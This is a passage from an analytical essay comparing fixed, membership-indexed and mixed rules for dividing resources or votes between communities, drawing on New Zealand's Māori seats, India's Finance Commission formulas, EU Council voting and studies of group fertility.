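The two communities' optimistic forecasts can't both be right. If A becomes 60% of the population, B gets 40 units instead of the 60 it expected when it signed. B may still be better off than it would have been after a fight, but it agreed to the deal partly because of a mistaken forecast. Each side can also try to increase its share by growing, which leads to the problems described in the case for fixed shares.

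Representatives may also fail to find such a deal. *It's a Bet!*, a paper in social psychology, argues that negotiators are most likely to construct contingent agreements when they thoroughly explore how to build on their differences. They are less likely to explore their differences this thoroughly when their concern for the relationship and their accountability are out of balance. A delegate who answers to an angry congregation might find it hard to defend a treaty that includes the other side's forecast.

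Risk can affect which kind of share the communities prefer, even when their forecasts agree. Suppose both think A is equally likely to end up with 20% or 80% of a population of 100, and each community's utility is the square root of its total units. An indexed share is then worth as much to each community as a guaranteed 45 units, so both would prefer a fixed 50.

But this holds only for a representative who cares about the community's total. Under a fixed share of 50, A's members get 2.5 units each if there are 20 of them and 0.63 if there are 80. Under an index, they each get 1.0 in both cases. A representative acting for the members would therefore see the fixed share as the gamble, although one acting for a worldview would see the index that way. This seems to me the best argument for indexing that doesn't assume people in different communities owe each other anything, since it relies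 only on what a cautious member of A would want for her own grandchildren.

Asking for a particular rule also signals what a party expects. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that offered an artist a royalty on each set sold, which suggested that it feared poor sales. They settled on an attractive fixed fee, which put the risk on the company, the party better able to bear it. Between communities, by contrast, a community that insists on a fixed share appears to expect its membership to shrink.

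### New Zealand's Māori seats

New Zealand has used both fixed and membership-indexed shares for the parliamentary seats reserved for Māori, the country's Indigenous people. Parliament created four of these seats in 1867, which *Māori electorates*, an encyclopedia article, calls a fairly modest concession for the number of Māori at the time. The number stayed at four for more than 120 years. The Electoral Act 1993 then tied it to the Māori electoral roll, which voters of Māori descent can join instead of the general roll. The number rose to five at the 1996 election, six in 1999 and seven in 2002, and has stayed at seven since.

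Officials work out the number in four steps:

1. They divide the number of voters on the Māori roll by the number of voters of Māori descent on both rolls.
2. They multiply the result by the whole population of Māori descent, including children. This gives the Māori electoral population.
3. They divide the South Island's general electoral population by 16, the number of general seats that the law guarantees the South Island. This gives the quota, or the number of people per seat.
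4. They divide the Māori electoral population by the quota and round to the nearest whole number.

Stats NZ's *Report of the Government Statistician to the Representation Commission* (2024) gives a Māori electoral population of 520,569 and a quota of 70,037 people per seat. Dividing the population by the quota gives 7.43, which rounds down to seven, so Māori kept seven seats. About 4,700 more people would have added an eighth. Because of the rounding, each Māori seat has an average of 74,367 people, 6% more than a general seat in the South Island.

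This formula gives weight to children who can't yet choose a roll by counting them in proportion to the choices adults make. Each adult's choice therefore counts for more than one person. On 2026 figures, a voter who moves to the Māori roll adds about 1.8 people to the Māori electoral population.

The Māori roll has grown a good deal since 2002 without producing an eighth seat, partly because the quota has grown too. NZ Herald reported that the South Island's general electoral population rose 7% between the 2018 and 2023 censuses, so the Māori electoral population had to rise 7% to keep the same ratio. Under a membership index, a community's share increases only if it grows faster than the others.

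By April 2026 Māori had enough people for at least eight seats, according to The Spinoff's *How many Māori seats should there be in parliament?* (2026). They would have about 16 if every eligible voter moved to the Māori roll, and could have as many as 20 by 2048. In *Latest data Māori roll defeats Paul Goldsmith's electoral restrictions*, Taonui (2026), a fierce critic of the government, puts the provisional roll for the November election at 331,479, up 41,179 since 2023. Part of the increase came from switching, as 40,136 people moved to the Māori roll between the two elections and 24,144 moved off it.

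An indexed share follows membership only if it is recalculated. In March 2026 the government introduced a bill to review the Māori seats every second parliamentary term, with the next review due before the 2032 election. Te Ao Māori News' *Te Pāti Māori says proposed bill suppresses representation* (2026) reported that Te Pāti Māori, which then held most of these seats, objected that the bill would keep their number at seven for at least two elections. The committee report on New Zealand Parliament's *Electoral (District Boundaries) Amendment Bill* (2026) states, however, that the 2029 election would use the existing boundaries even without the bill. Population figures from a March 2028 census would not be ready until about May 2029, too late to redraw the boundaries for that election. Officials considered a one-off review using other data, but warned that the public and the parties might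 not trust it. The Green Party wanted a review in every electoral cycle, so that a fast-growing population would not have to wait.

The Māori seats are an easier test of indexing than income would be. Under New Zealand's mixed-member proportional system, a separate party vote normally determines each party's total number of seats, so an extra Māori seat changes whom a member of Parliament answers to and usually takes nothing from another party. The exception is an overhang, when a party wins more electorates than its party vote entitles it to and Parliament expands to fit them. After the 2026 election there were ten overhang seats, six for National and four for Te Pāti Māori.

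David Seymour, who leads the ACT party, responded by suggesting a binding referendum on abolishing the Māori seats, possibly in November 2027 (Oliver 2026, *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum*). Jones (2026), in *The Māori seats aren't the problem with MMP*, replies that Parliament could fix the overhang in other ways. Both sides can cite the Royal Commission of 1986, which thought separate seats would be unnecessary under the new voting system but valued having Māori members who answer to Māori voters. ACT and its two coalition partners won 65 of the 130 seats (MacManus 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*), so they would need help from another party to pass a referendum law.

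## Rules between the two

After B grows from 40 members to 120, A receives 60 units under fixed shares and 33.3 under indexing. The parties could also agree on a *mixed rule* between the two, which lets shares respond to membership, but less than proportionally, with a delay, or within limits. Governments use several such rules to divide tax revenue, parliamentary seats and votes.

### Averaging, and India's tax formula

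The parties can average the two shares. If both count equally, A gets 46.7 units and B gets 53.3, which is 0.78 a head in A and 0.44 in B. The shares still start at 60 and 40, and a new member adds half as much to a community's share as under full indexing. The weights can also be unequal, which gives negotiators a single number to bargain over even if they agree on little else. If the pool is votes, an equal average delays B's majority from its sixty-first member to its ninety-first.

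India has used something similar for tax revenue. Roughly every five years, a Finance Commission recommends how to divide the states' part of central taxes, which is 41% of the divisible pool in the latest award. For decades the commissions took their population figures from the 1971 census, so a state that grew quickly after 1971 gained nothing under the population criterion. The Sixteenth Finance Commission's *Report for 2026-31* shows how that changed:

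| Weight in the formula (%) | 13th | 14th | 15th | 16th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 1971 | 25 | 17.5 | – | – |
| Population in 2011 | – | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Low fertility or slow growth | – | – | 12.5 | 10 |

The Fourteenth Commission used a weighted average of two headcounts, one from 1971 and one from 2011. If A and B divided their whole pool using the same weights, with their starting headcount in place of the 1971 figure and their later headcount in place of the 2011 figure, A would get 50.3 units and B 49.7.

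The Fifteenth Commission's terms of reference then required it to use 2011 figures. According to The India Forum's *Continuity and Change in the 16th Finance Commission*, some states made a representation to the President about those terms. The commission agreed that a sudden change of census shouldn't penalise states that had slowed their population growth, so it added a reward for low fertility. It set each state's share of this reward in proportion to the state's 1971 population divided by its total fertility rate (roughly, the number of children a woman has). A state with a rate of 1.5 got twice as much for each person in its 1971 population as a state with a rate of 3.

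The Sixteenth Commission wants to phase this reward out because it now worries that India's population will age before the country becomes rich. Every replacement it considered would have changed the states' shares more than it wanted, so it cut the reward's weight from 12.5% to 10% and changed the formula. The new formula divides each state's 2011 population by its population growth between 1971 and 2011.

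This formula may bring back the 1971 census, although the commission says it has fully moved to 2011 figures. If "growth" means the 2011 population divided by the 1971 population, then multiplying the 2011 population by the inverse gives the 1971 population. On this reading, the latest award reverses the Fourteenth's weights, with 17.5% for the newer count and 10% for the older one, and A and B would get 43.0 and 57.0. If "growth" means the percentage increase, the formula favours slow growers even more, and it doesn't work for a community like A, whose zero growth would be the divisor.

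Nobody can change how many children people had between 1971 and 2011, so the criterion compensates states for past restraint without giving today's parents a reason to have smaller families.

Population also matters more in the latest award than its 17.5% weight suggests. The largest criterion, at 42.5%, gives poorer states more per person and multiplies that amount by each state's 2011 population. Kerala, with 2.8% of the population in 2011, received 2.50% of the states' money under the Fourteenth Commission, 1.93% under the Fifteenth and 2.38% under the Sixteenth. Tamil Nadu's share rose slightly, from 4.02% to 4.08% and then 4.10%. The commissions also changed several other criteria, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new census. The government accepted the latest award in February 2026, as Down To Earth's *16th Finance Commission* reported.

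### Square-root weights

Another rule makes a community's weight the square root of its membership. Its best-known justification comes from the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who was thinking about international bodies in which each country's delegate votes on behalf of its citizens. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a country has *N* voters, each as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the others. One voter decides the result only when the rest split evenly, and the chance of that is proportional to 1/√*N*.
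2. A citizen's influence on the international body is that chance multiplied by the chance that the country's delegate decides the vote there.
3. For citizens of every country to have equal influence, a delegate's voting power must therefore be proportional to √*N*.

VoxEU's *Poland's square root-ness* applies Penrose's rule to the Council of the European Union, where ministers vote for their countries. Germany has about 160 times as many people as Luxembourg, but by this rule a German voter has about 1/13 of a Luxembourger's power in a national election, rather than 1/160. The German minister should therefore have about 13 times the power of Luxembourg's.

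Sweden pushed for square-root weights during treaty talks in 2000. Poland later proposed a version called the Jagiellonian Compromise, which also sets the quota of votes needed to pass a law. The quota matters because it affects a delegate's chance of deciding a vote, which is not the same as the delegate's weight. Kurth (2007) calculated the best quota exactly for the 27 states that were then members in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*. The governments instead chose a double majority, under which a law needs the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. This rule is also mixed because one threshold counts every state equally and the other follows population.

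Századvég, a Hungarian think tank, revived the square-root proposal in its *PROPOSAL for reforming voting rules in the Council of the European Union* (2021). It expected the countries of its region to lose several percent of their influence in the coming decades because of demographic decline. A group that expects to shrink relative to the others has a reason to favor a rule that gives less weight to size.

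In the example, A's weight is √60, or 7.7, and B's rises from 6.3 to 11.0. The division moves from 55 and 45 at the signing to 41.4 and 58.6 later. A therefore loses five units before B gains any members, and would probably want something in return for signing.

Penrose's argument doesn't transfer well to value communities. It assumes that people vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, but members of a value community tend to agree with each other. If everyone in B votes the same way, B's delegate speaks for 120 people and A's for 60, which favors proportional weights. With only two communities and simple majority voting, using square roots doesn't change who wins, because B still overtakes A at 61 members. Penrose's argument is also about the chance of deciding a vote, so it gives no reason to divide land or income by square roots. For those pools, the rule is just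 a compromise between ignoring size and dividing in proportion to it.

### Floors and caps

The parties could instead guarantee every community a minimum and divide the rest by headcount. Pukelsheim, in *Putting Citizens First*, proposes this for the European Parliament under the name Fix+Prop. Each of the 27 states gets six seats, for a total of 162 out of 751. The other 589 are divided by population, at about one seat for every 822,000 people, but no state may have more than 96 seats in total. Only Germany reaches the cap, which reduces its proportional seats from 100 to 90.

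Suppose A and B each get 25 units and headcount divides the other 50. Their shares are 55 and 45 at the start, then 41.7 and 58.3, almost the same as with square roots. This version is much easier to explain to members, and the parties can see exactly how much of the pool membership growth cannot affect.

Pukelsheim also shows why the parties should write down a formula rather than a list of aims. The Parliament had required that members from more populous states each represent more people. National leaders then broke this requirement by giving Italy one extra seat to close a deal. Each Italian member now represented 804,818 people, fewer than the 810,339 represented by each member from Spain, a smaller state. For some sizes of parliament, no allocation of whole seats meets all the Parliament's conditions.

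A floor can also apply only when indexing would take a community's share below it. Suppose the parties index their shares to membership but agree that neither share can fall below 40%. B gains the full indexed amount from each new member until it has 90 members, when A's share reaches the floor. Further growth brings B nothing, so at 120 members B has 60 units and A has 40. While A is at the floor, it doesn't gain from adding a few members either.

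The floor may discourage a race even before any community's share drops to it. When two equal communities race under full indexing, each receives 50 units and spends 25 of them on members. With the floor, a community that refuses to race could still receive 40 units and spend very little on members.

Floors favor small parties, sometimes far out of proportion to their size. India's formula also gives money for land area, and recent commissions credited every state with at least 2% of the total. Twelve states with 11.3% of the land between them therefore counted as having 24%. The Sixteenth Commission gives the example of two equally crowded states, one with 2.1% of the land and one with 0.2%. Under the 2% floor, the smaller state gets about ten times as much per person. The commission thought abolishing the floor would hurt some small states too much, so it lowered the floor to 1.5%. It also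 cut the weight of area from 15% to 10%, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary*.

Limits can also apply to the speed of change. India's central government asked the commission for "caps and collars" on the amounts per person, so that no state would gain or lose abruptly when a formula changed. If A's share could fall by at most five points at each ten-year review, it would still fall from 60 to 33.3, but over six reviews, which would give A sixty years to adjust.

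### Delays

Using old membership figures has a similar effect. India's 2026–31 award uses the 2011 census, so its population figures will be 15 to 20 years old.

Suppose B grows by 2% a year and the parties always use membership figures from twenty years earlier. When B reaches 120 members, the portions are still based on 81, so A receives 42.6 and B receives 57.4. If B then stops growing, A's portion keeps falling for twenty years, until it reaches 33.3.

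A delay makes growth less attractive because a community spends resources on new members now and receives its reward later. A community that values next year's resources 3% less than this year's would value a reward that starts in twenty years at 55% of one that starts immediately, and a reward that starts in fifty years at 23%. But a community planning for a thousand years might not discount the future at all. It would lose 2% of the reward to a twenty-year delay, which would hardly change its plans.

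Delays also leave B's youngest members uncounted for their first twenty years, when they depend most on others. Someone who thinks creators should provide for their children might welcome this.

### Forecast base dates

The debate about emission rights produced the idea of using a forecast of membership instead. In *One World* (2002), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. His later essay *A new world*, published by BBVA OpenMind, compares the atmosphere to a cake. If eight people would each enjoy a quarter of it, the most obviously fair division is an equal one. The United States had under 5% of the world's people and about 25% of its emissions, so it was taking about five times its equal share.

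Population growth complicates equal per-person shares. Progressive Economics Forum's *Equal per capita CO2 emissions vs global population growth* (2007), a Canadian blog post, calculated that three billion extra people by 2050 would be entitled to about a third of global emissions. The post concluded that anyone serious about equal shares would also have to discuss population targets. Others worried that governments would encourage births or inflate their censuses to get a larger quota. De la Croix and Gosseries doubted that the reward would be large enough to matter.

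Governments could remove the reward by basing each country's quota on its population on the day they sign. But Singer pointed out that some countries have many young people who are about to start families, so their populations will grow even if each couple has few children. A headcount at signing would be hardest on those countries. He suggested using the United Nations' population forecasts for the next fifty years instead. A country that grew less than forecast would then have more emission rights per citizen, and one that grew more would have fewer, without changing any other country's quota.

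Suppose that A and B expect B to have 80 members at the later date. A's portion is then fixed at 42.9 units and B's at 57.1, whatever B's actual size. If B has 120 members, each of them gets 0.48 units, and if it has only 60, each gets 0.95. So A helps provide for the growth both sides expected, and B alone provides for any beyond it. This seems a reasonable way to settle who should provide for new members, at least when most of the expected growth comes from people who are already alive and will have children of their own.

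The parties should forecast membership for each year separately. If they used the forecast of 80 members for B from the first day, B's 40 members would get 1.43 units each while A's members got 0.71. The parties also need to decide what happens when the forecast runs out. If they then make a new one starting from actual membership, a community that grows will still get a larger share, about fifty years later. The forecast could be biased as well as honestly mistaken, because each side would like the forecasters to expect it to grow.

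### Growth spending and the incentive to split

Under full indexing, two equal communities that compete for members together spend half the pool on recruiting them. With square-root weights, 1% more members raises a community's weight by about 0.5%, so each new member adds half as much to its share and the two spend a quarter of the pool. Giving each community the average of its fixed and indexed shares also halves the gain from each member, so spending is again a quarter of the pool. The table compares the rules, using a forecast of 80 members for B and a discount rate of 3% for the delay.

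| Rule | Portions of A and B at the start | Portions when B has 120 | Per head in A and B | Growth spending by two equal communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 1.0, 0.33 | none |
| Equal average | 60, 40 | 46.7, 53.3 | 0.78, 0.44 | 25% of the pool |
| Yearly forecast | 60, 40 | 42.9, 57.1 | 0.71, 0.48 | none |
| 20-year delay | 60, 40 | 42.6, 57.4 | 0.71, 0.48 | 28% |
| 25 units each, rest by headcount | 55, 45 | 41.7, 58.3 | 0.69, 0.49 | 25% |
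| Square root | 55, 45 | 41.4, 58.6 | 0.69, 0.49 | 25% |
| Indexed | 60, 40 | 33.3, 66.7 | 0.56, 0.56 | 50% |

The parties can also combine rules. An equal average with a twenty-year delay would bring the spending down to about 14%.

Square-root weights reward communities for splitting, a flaw the table doesn't show. A community of 100 members has a weight of 10, but if it divides into four communities of 25, each has a weight of 5, for a total of 20. Under proportional indexing, the total is 100 either way, so splitting gains nothing.

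When B has 120 members, it could split into four communities of 30 and raise its combined portion from 58.6 units to 73.9, which is more than full indexing would give it. A would presumably split as well. If both kept splitting until every person was a separate party, everyone would have a weight of 1 and the portions would be 33.3 and 66.7, as under indexing. A square-root rule therefore remains a compromise only if someone controls who counts as a party. The EU can do this because a country can't easily become four. A religious denomination or a political movement could easily divide on paper, and someone would have to judge whether the new groups actually disagreed about anything.

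India's latest award contains a small example. The Sixteenth Commission added a criterion for each state's contribution to the economy, and used the square root of each state's output because outputs varied so widely. Two states with equal output therefore get 41% more together under this criterion than they would as a single state. Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, which were one state until the last decade, now benefit from this, although they separated long before the criterion existed.

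Guaranteed minimums have the same flaw, since an EU country that split in two would have twelve fixed seats under Fix+Prop instead of six. Averaging avoids this flaw as long as the successors have to divide the parent community's fixed share, much as a person's copies might have to share one vote. An equal average also doesn't change the starting shares, and it leads communities to spend no more on growth than the square root does. It is better than the square root for dividing resources, unless the parties have a separate reason to favour small communities.

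## Do communities have more children to gain weight?

The growth-spending figures for indexed and mixed rules assume that a community adds members whenever the extra share is worth more than the cost of adding them. For human communities, that means recruiting people or having more children. Economists have shown how competition between groups could raise birth rates, and in several countries people do have more children where their group is smaller. But the differences are modest and have other possible explanations. The groups were also mostly competing for land, jobs and influence, without a written formula that based shares on headcount.

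### Two clans and one crop

In *Easter Island's Collapse* (de la Croix and Dottori 2007), two clans live on an island and divide its crop. Neither has secure property rights, so each clan's share depends on what would happen if they fought. The model has four steps:

1. Each clan decides how many children its adults will have, taking the other clan's decision as given.
2. When the children have grown up, the clans bargain over the crop. If they fail to agree, they go to war, the winner takes everything, and a fraction ω of the crop goes to waste.
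3. Clan 1 wins with probability π = *N*₁^μ/(*N*₁^μ + *N*₂^μ), where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of young adults and μ measures how much numbers matter. A clan with 60% of the fighters wins 60% of the time if μ = 1 and 69% of the time if μ = 2.
4. Clan 1's share of the crop is γω + π(1 − ω). The constant γ stands for bargaining strength that has nothing to do with numbers, such as better land.

Parents care about the share because their children will support them in old age.

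If μ = 1 and war wastes nothing, a clan's share equals its fraction of the adults, which is a membership-indexed share enforced by the threat of war. If war would waste half the crop, the share is halfway between π and the constant γ, much like the equal average of fixed and indexed shares. The more a war would waste, the closer the bargained share is to a fixed one, and in the model the clans respond by having fewer children.

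Each clan does best to have more children when the other does, but this need not make the population grow. In the simplest case, μ is 1, war wastes nothing, children take no effort to raise, and the size of the crop doesn't depend on labour. Each clan's number of children per adult is then the cube root of the ratio of the other clan's size to its own. If A and B were such clans, A's 60 adults would have 0.87 children each and B's 40 would have 1.14. The next generation would number 52 in A and 46 in B, and both clans would eventually settle at 49. This race is much milder than the one in the case for fixed shares, partly because de la Croix and Dottori assume that each extra child adds less to the parents' support than the one before.

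The population grows rapidly when numbers count more than proportionally. In one simulation, the clans start with 90 and 100 adults, μ is 1.3 and war wastes a tenth of the crop. They have 1.47 and 1.36 children per adult, so the population grows by 41% in a generation, while the smaller clan's share rises only from 46.9% to 49.2%. At that rate, the clans would in four generations exceed the roughly 667 people the island can support in the long run, given the paper's figures for natural resources.

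Collapse is more likely when wars do little damage, when the size of each clan decides who wins, when trees and soil recover slowly, and when parents depend more on their children in old age. Higher productivity also raises the risk, because clans that harvest more can support more children. If one clan has a large advantage unrelated to its size and war is very damaging, the race to have more children can weaken, since the weaker clan knows that extra children would gain it little.

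De la Croix and Dottori compare Easter Island with Tikopia, a Pacific island of five square kilometres whose population stayed near 1,200 for centuries. Tikopians limited births through celibacy, contraception, abortion and infanticide, and their chiefs preached zero population growth at a yearly ritual. They suggest several reasons why a population race was less likely on Tikopia. The island had about twenty cyclones a decade and fields that needed constant weeding, so time spent fighting reduced food production more than it did on Easter Island. Tikopia's razor-sharp rock probably helped defenders, while people could walk easily across most of Easter Island. Easter Island was also colder and drier, so its trees grew back more slowly.

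A model with eleven parameters can easily fit two islands, especially when its builders already know what happened on each. The Easter Island collapse may never have happened. Archaeologists have since disputed it, and a 2024 study of ancient DNA from the island found no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived. The model still works as theory, but it no longer has its main historical example.

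### Why parents may ignore their group's size

In De la Croix and Dottori's model, clans decide how many children their members have. Bezin, Chabé-Ferret and de la Croix (2025), in *Strategic Fertility, Education Choices, and Conflicts in Deeply Divided Societies*, also consider parents who decide for themselves. In their model, two groups compete for profits that nobody has a secure right to. A group's power depends on how many adults it has and how well educated they are. Parents pay to raise and educate their children, who later support them. Nobody can switch groups.

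Parents bear the costs of their own children, while the whole group shares any gain in power. A single family is also too small to change its group's power. Parents compare what a child costs them with the support the child will provide, and both are the same in a large group as in a small one. So without norms that coordinate the group, its size has no effect on fertility or schooling.

The same thing happens under an index. When B gains a forty-first member, the child's family gains nearly all of the child's amount, although 0.40 units of that amount come from other members of B. A family in A would also gain nearly all of the amount for a new child there.

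Suppose a church or a council of elders sets one family-size norm for the whole group, aiming to make the typical household as well off as possible. It will count the 0.40 units that a birth takes from other members, which the parents ignored. A small group passes more of this loss on to its rival than a large group does, so in the simplest version of the model, small groups choose more children.

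Bezin and colleagues describe this as the weaker side fighting harder. But the term that norms add to their equation for births is a loss, and it is larger for large groups, so the model is also consistent with large groups holding their births down. Even if small groups do have more children, that doesn't prove they are competing. The prediction also depends on what the people who set the norm want. Leaders who cared about the group's total rather than the typical household would ignore the 0.40 units too, because that amount stays within the group.

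Schooling gives a group another way to gain power without adding people who need a share. In the model, if schooling and numbers matter equally, smaller groups have more children and also educate them better. If schooling matters more, the smallest groups have few children and educate them heavily, because each extra child has become expensive. In an extension, groups must pay to set up an institution that coordinates their members, and only small groups do so when the cost is moderate.

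### Religious groups in Indonesia

Bezin and colleagues tested their model with Indonesian censuses from 1971 to 2010. They calculated each religion's share of the population in 269 regencies, the districts below provinces. They looked at the number of children born to each of 3.2 million women aged 45 to 59, and at the schooling of 6.2 million people aged 26 to 32. Indonesia suits the theory because local groups compete for government jobs and contracts, and voters usually support candidates of their own religion.

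The researchers ranked people by the local share of their religious group. Women in the second-lowest tenth had about 4 surviving children, compared with 3.6 for women in median-sized groups. Young adults in that tenth also had about half a year more schooling. Fertility fell as groups got larger, until about the seventh tenth, and then levelled off.

The groups in the smallest 5% were an exception. Women in these groups had about as few children as women in large majorities, but the young adults had around ten years of schooling, two more than those in the next 5%. This matches the version of the model in which schooling matters more than numbers. The overall pattern remained when the researchers controlled for a woman's own schooling, marital status and religion, and when they left out women who had moved away from the region where they were born.

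This is weaker evidence about minorities than it first appears, because most non-Muslims fall into the lowest tenth and the groups above it are mainly Muslim. The difference between 4 and 3.6 children is therefore largely a difference between Muslims in mixed regencies and Muslims in regencies where nearly everyone is Muslim. Those places may differ in ways the census doesn't record. Bezin and colleagues had no outside event that changed the size of some groups but not others, and they say they can't rule out such differences.

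They also didn't measure the norms themselves. Their main example is the Batak people of northern Sumatra, who value both large families and education. A traditional poem at Batak weddings wishes the couple 17 sons and 16 daughters, and an ethnographer explains that people see families with many sons as strong and able to defend their property. But that would give a family a reason to want sons whatever its religious group's share of the regency.

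### China, Malaysia and the exceptions

The same method gave similar results in China and Malaysia, where smaller groups tended to have more children and more schooling. But China's birth limits applied to the Han majority and exempted ethnic minorities, so the law itself could explain why smaller groups there had more children. Bezin and colleagues treat the policy as a low fertility norm that the Han chose for themselves.

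Chinese minorities also had fewer children after the birth limits began, although the limits didn't apply to them. VoxChina's *Spillovers in Childbearing Decisions and Fertility Transitions* reports that couples had about 0.65 fewer births for each birth fewer among other couples. It suggests that they were either conforming to others or trying to spend as much on each child as their neighbours. Groups competing over population size would show much the same pattern, since each group in the clan model also has fewer children when the other does.

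How one group responds to another's births is easier to see in Malaysia. Many ethnic Chinese parents there consider the Year of the Dragon a lucky time to have a child, but Malays don't. Beam and Shrestha (2020), in *Superstition, Fertility, and Interethnic Spillovers*, found that Chinese birth rates rose by 14.3% in the dragon years of 1976 and 1988, while Malay birth rates fell by 1.9%. That is about 0.3 fewer Malay births for every extra Chinese birth. If the two groups were competing to have more children, the Malay birth rate should have risen.

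Crowded hospitals and schools are the likely reason. Malay births fell by 2.8% in districts with fewer teachers, health workers and other resources, but by only 0.5% in better-supplied districts. In tiger years, which many Chinese consider unlucky, Malay births rose. This shows parents responding to the disadvantages their own children would face, as in the model without norms. It is not a full test of the race model, because a single large birth cohort hardly changes the balance between two groups.

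Several countries don't fit the Indonesian pattern. In Thailand, fertility hardly varied with group size, which Bezin and colleagues attribute to religious groups that don't coordinate. Of the four African countries they examined, only Senegal resembled China and Malaysia. In Ethiopia and Mozambique, small groups had fewer children and more schooling, possibly because of wars, famines and limited access to education. The model can explain flat fertility by a lack of norms, and low fertility in tiny groups by the value of schooling, so many different results would count as support for it.

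In the United States, the relationship appears to be the reverse. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *More Diversity, Fewer Kids*, people have more children where more people of their own race live nearby. Groups that don't compete collectively for local jobs and contracts may have little reason to behave like those in the model, but the American result also shows that living among one's own group can affect births for other reasons, perhaps by making it easier to find a partner.

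### Malaysia's ethnic quotas

The closest example of a change in the rule itself is Malaysia's New Economic Policy, which the government introduced in 1971 after race riots in 1969. The policy set quotas for Malays in universities, the civil service and private employment. In the 1980s, the government adopted a target of 70 million people by 2100, about five times the population at the time. It encouraged families to have five children and extended maternity benefits from the third child to the fifth.

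Govindasamy's *Ethnic Fertility Differentials in Peninsular Malaysia* (1991) used family surveys from 1976 and 1988 to study how these policies affected the number of children women wanted. Differences between ethnic groups remained after she controlled for social and economic characteristics. She concluded that the quotas had made Malays more willing to respond to the campaign for larger families, because their children could expect subsidised education and jobs. Chinese and Indian families had less to gain from the campaign and felt less secure.

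Actual births partly fit this account. Malay women had 5.1 children on average in 1970 and 4.5 in 1987, while the Chinese average fell from 4.6 to 2.3. But Chinese fertility was already falling relative to Malay fertility before the quotas, from 40% above it in 1947 to 9% below it in 1970. Both surveys came after 1971, so Govindasamy couldn't compare what women wanted before and after the quotas began.

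A quota that reserves a constant fraction of university places is also closer to a fixed share than to a membership-indexed share. If Malays have more children, more of them compete for the same reserved places. The quotas probably affected births by improving each child's prospects, which can happen under either kind of share.

Malaysia's Chinese community is evidence against the idea that groups generally respond to a loss of weight by having more children. Its share of the peninsula's population fell from 38% in 1947 to 32% in 1988, while its birth rate kept falling. By 2022, Chinese women were having 0.8 children on average and Malay women 2.1, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cultural differences behind Malay, Chinese fertility rate imbalance, says academic* (2024). The academic interviewed for the article pointed to the rising cost of childcare, education, housing and healthcare.

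### Religion, poverty and insecurity

Religious teaching is the simplest rival explanation, since some religions encourage large families regardless of politics. In Indonesia, Bezin and colleagues controlled for religion, so a general difference between Muslims and Christians can't explain their result. But teaching can vary within a religion, and they cite reports that some local religious leaders promote large families because they think low fertility and formal education interfere with passing on tradition. Such leaders might create the norms in the model for reasons unrelated to power.

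Poverty and lack of schooling also go with high birth rates, but adjusting for them isn't enough to show whether a community is having more children to gain weight. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025), in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, found that such factors correlate well with differences between countries but only weakly with changes within countries over the past 60 years. If two groups still have different birth rates after a study controls for income and schooling, the reason may therefore be something other than strategy.

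Being a minority could raise or lower a group's birth rate. Under the minority status hypothesis, which Govindasamy discusses, members of a disadvantaged minority who want to move up socially will delay or limit childbearing, unless their culture strongly favours large families. This would explain why Indonesia's smallest groups have few children and long schooling about as well as competition for power does. *Differences in fertility behavior and uncertainty* (Chabe-Ferret and Melindi Ghidi, 2013) instead uses uncertainty to explain why groups with similar social and economic characteristics have different birth rates.

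Insecurity is hardest to separate from competition for power, because the two often occur together. In *The political economy of fertility*, Janus (2013) models ethnic groups that fight over resources and predicts higher fertility where diversity is high, institutions are weak, or both. Comparing countries, he found higher birth rates where the product of ethnic diversity and institutional weakness was larger. Félix (2011) found that birth rates fall as countries become more democratic, and attributed this to lower risk for society as a whole. Her explanation could account for part of Janus's result if diverse countries with weak institutions are also especially dangerous.

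The Israeli-Palestinian conflict is often described as a population race. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, liked to say that "the womb of the Arab woman is my strongest weapon" (Khawaja, 2018, *The Politics of Demography in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*). In *Protracted National Conflict and Fertility Change*, Fargues (2000) links unusually high and irregular birth rates on both sides to the conflict. But he also found that fertility converged among Jews from different countries, while it diverged among Palestinians, who had begun as one society. If Palestinians were following a single national strategy, their birth rates shouldn't have diverged. By 2018, Jewish and Arab women in Israel were both having 3.1 children on average.

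A leader's boast is also poor evidence of why parents have children. The Canadian Jewish News' *Quebec demographer surprised by Mideast conflict's effect on fertility* reports that the researcher Simard-Gendron found that Jewish and Palestinian women knew about the demographic contest but gave more weight to traditional values. She thinks insecurity may have helped to lower the Palestinian birth rate. Other researchers use insecurity to explain high birth rates, so it explains little unless we know when it raises births and when it lowers them.

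### From informal power to a written index

Competition for power probably affects births in some places, particularly where institutions are weak and groups can influence their members. The effect seems small compared with the races in the models. In Indonesia, the difference between 4 and 3.6 surviving children is about 11%. Even if the whole difference were strategic and B's families kept having 11% more children than A's, B would need about four generations to grow from 40% of the population to half.

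A written index could produce a stronger response. De la Croix and Dottori's clans have to wait until their children can fight, but a baby can raise an indexed share at the next census. The reward would also be certain enough for leaders to share it with parents in advance. B's leaders could offer a family up to the full growth incentive for having another child and be no worse off. Under fixed shares, the same bonus would all have to come out of B's existing portion. Malaysia's benefits for larger families are the closest example in these studies, but the government offered them to every ethnic group and wanted a larger national population.

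An agreement could also lower births. If people have large families partly because they fear attack or expropriation, a settlement that both sides trust would give them less reason to. Bezin and colleagues similarly argue that good institutions would remove the need to compete for future resources through children. But secure rights remove that need only if shares don't depend on group size. If shares are indexed to membership, the security might reduce births while the formula increases them, and none of these studies measures the size of either effect. India's protection of slow-growing states' parliamentary seats is evidence of what officials feared, but parents may not have considered seats when deciding how many children to have.

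The response would probably also differ between communities. A church that already advises its members on family size, runs schools and can support large families could fairly easily respond to an index by encouraging members to have more children. A political movement whose members rarely meet would find this much harder, and would probably do better to spend its money on recruiting.

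## Do communities recruit, and do people switch, when numbers bring benefits?

People may join a community's roll for three reasons. They may convert sincerely, coming to share the community's values. They may change their declared identity while believing and living as before. Or they may join because the community pays them to.

Each of these people adds the same amount to an indexed share, because the share depends only on a headcount. If a share is meant to reflect support for a set of values, only the sincere converts among them should count. People who think claims belong to persons have less to object to, since a person needs an income whichever community lists them as a member.

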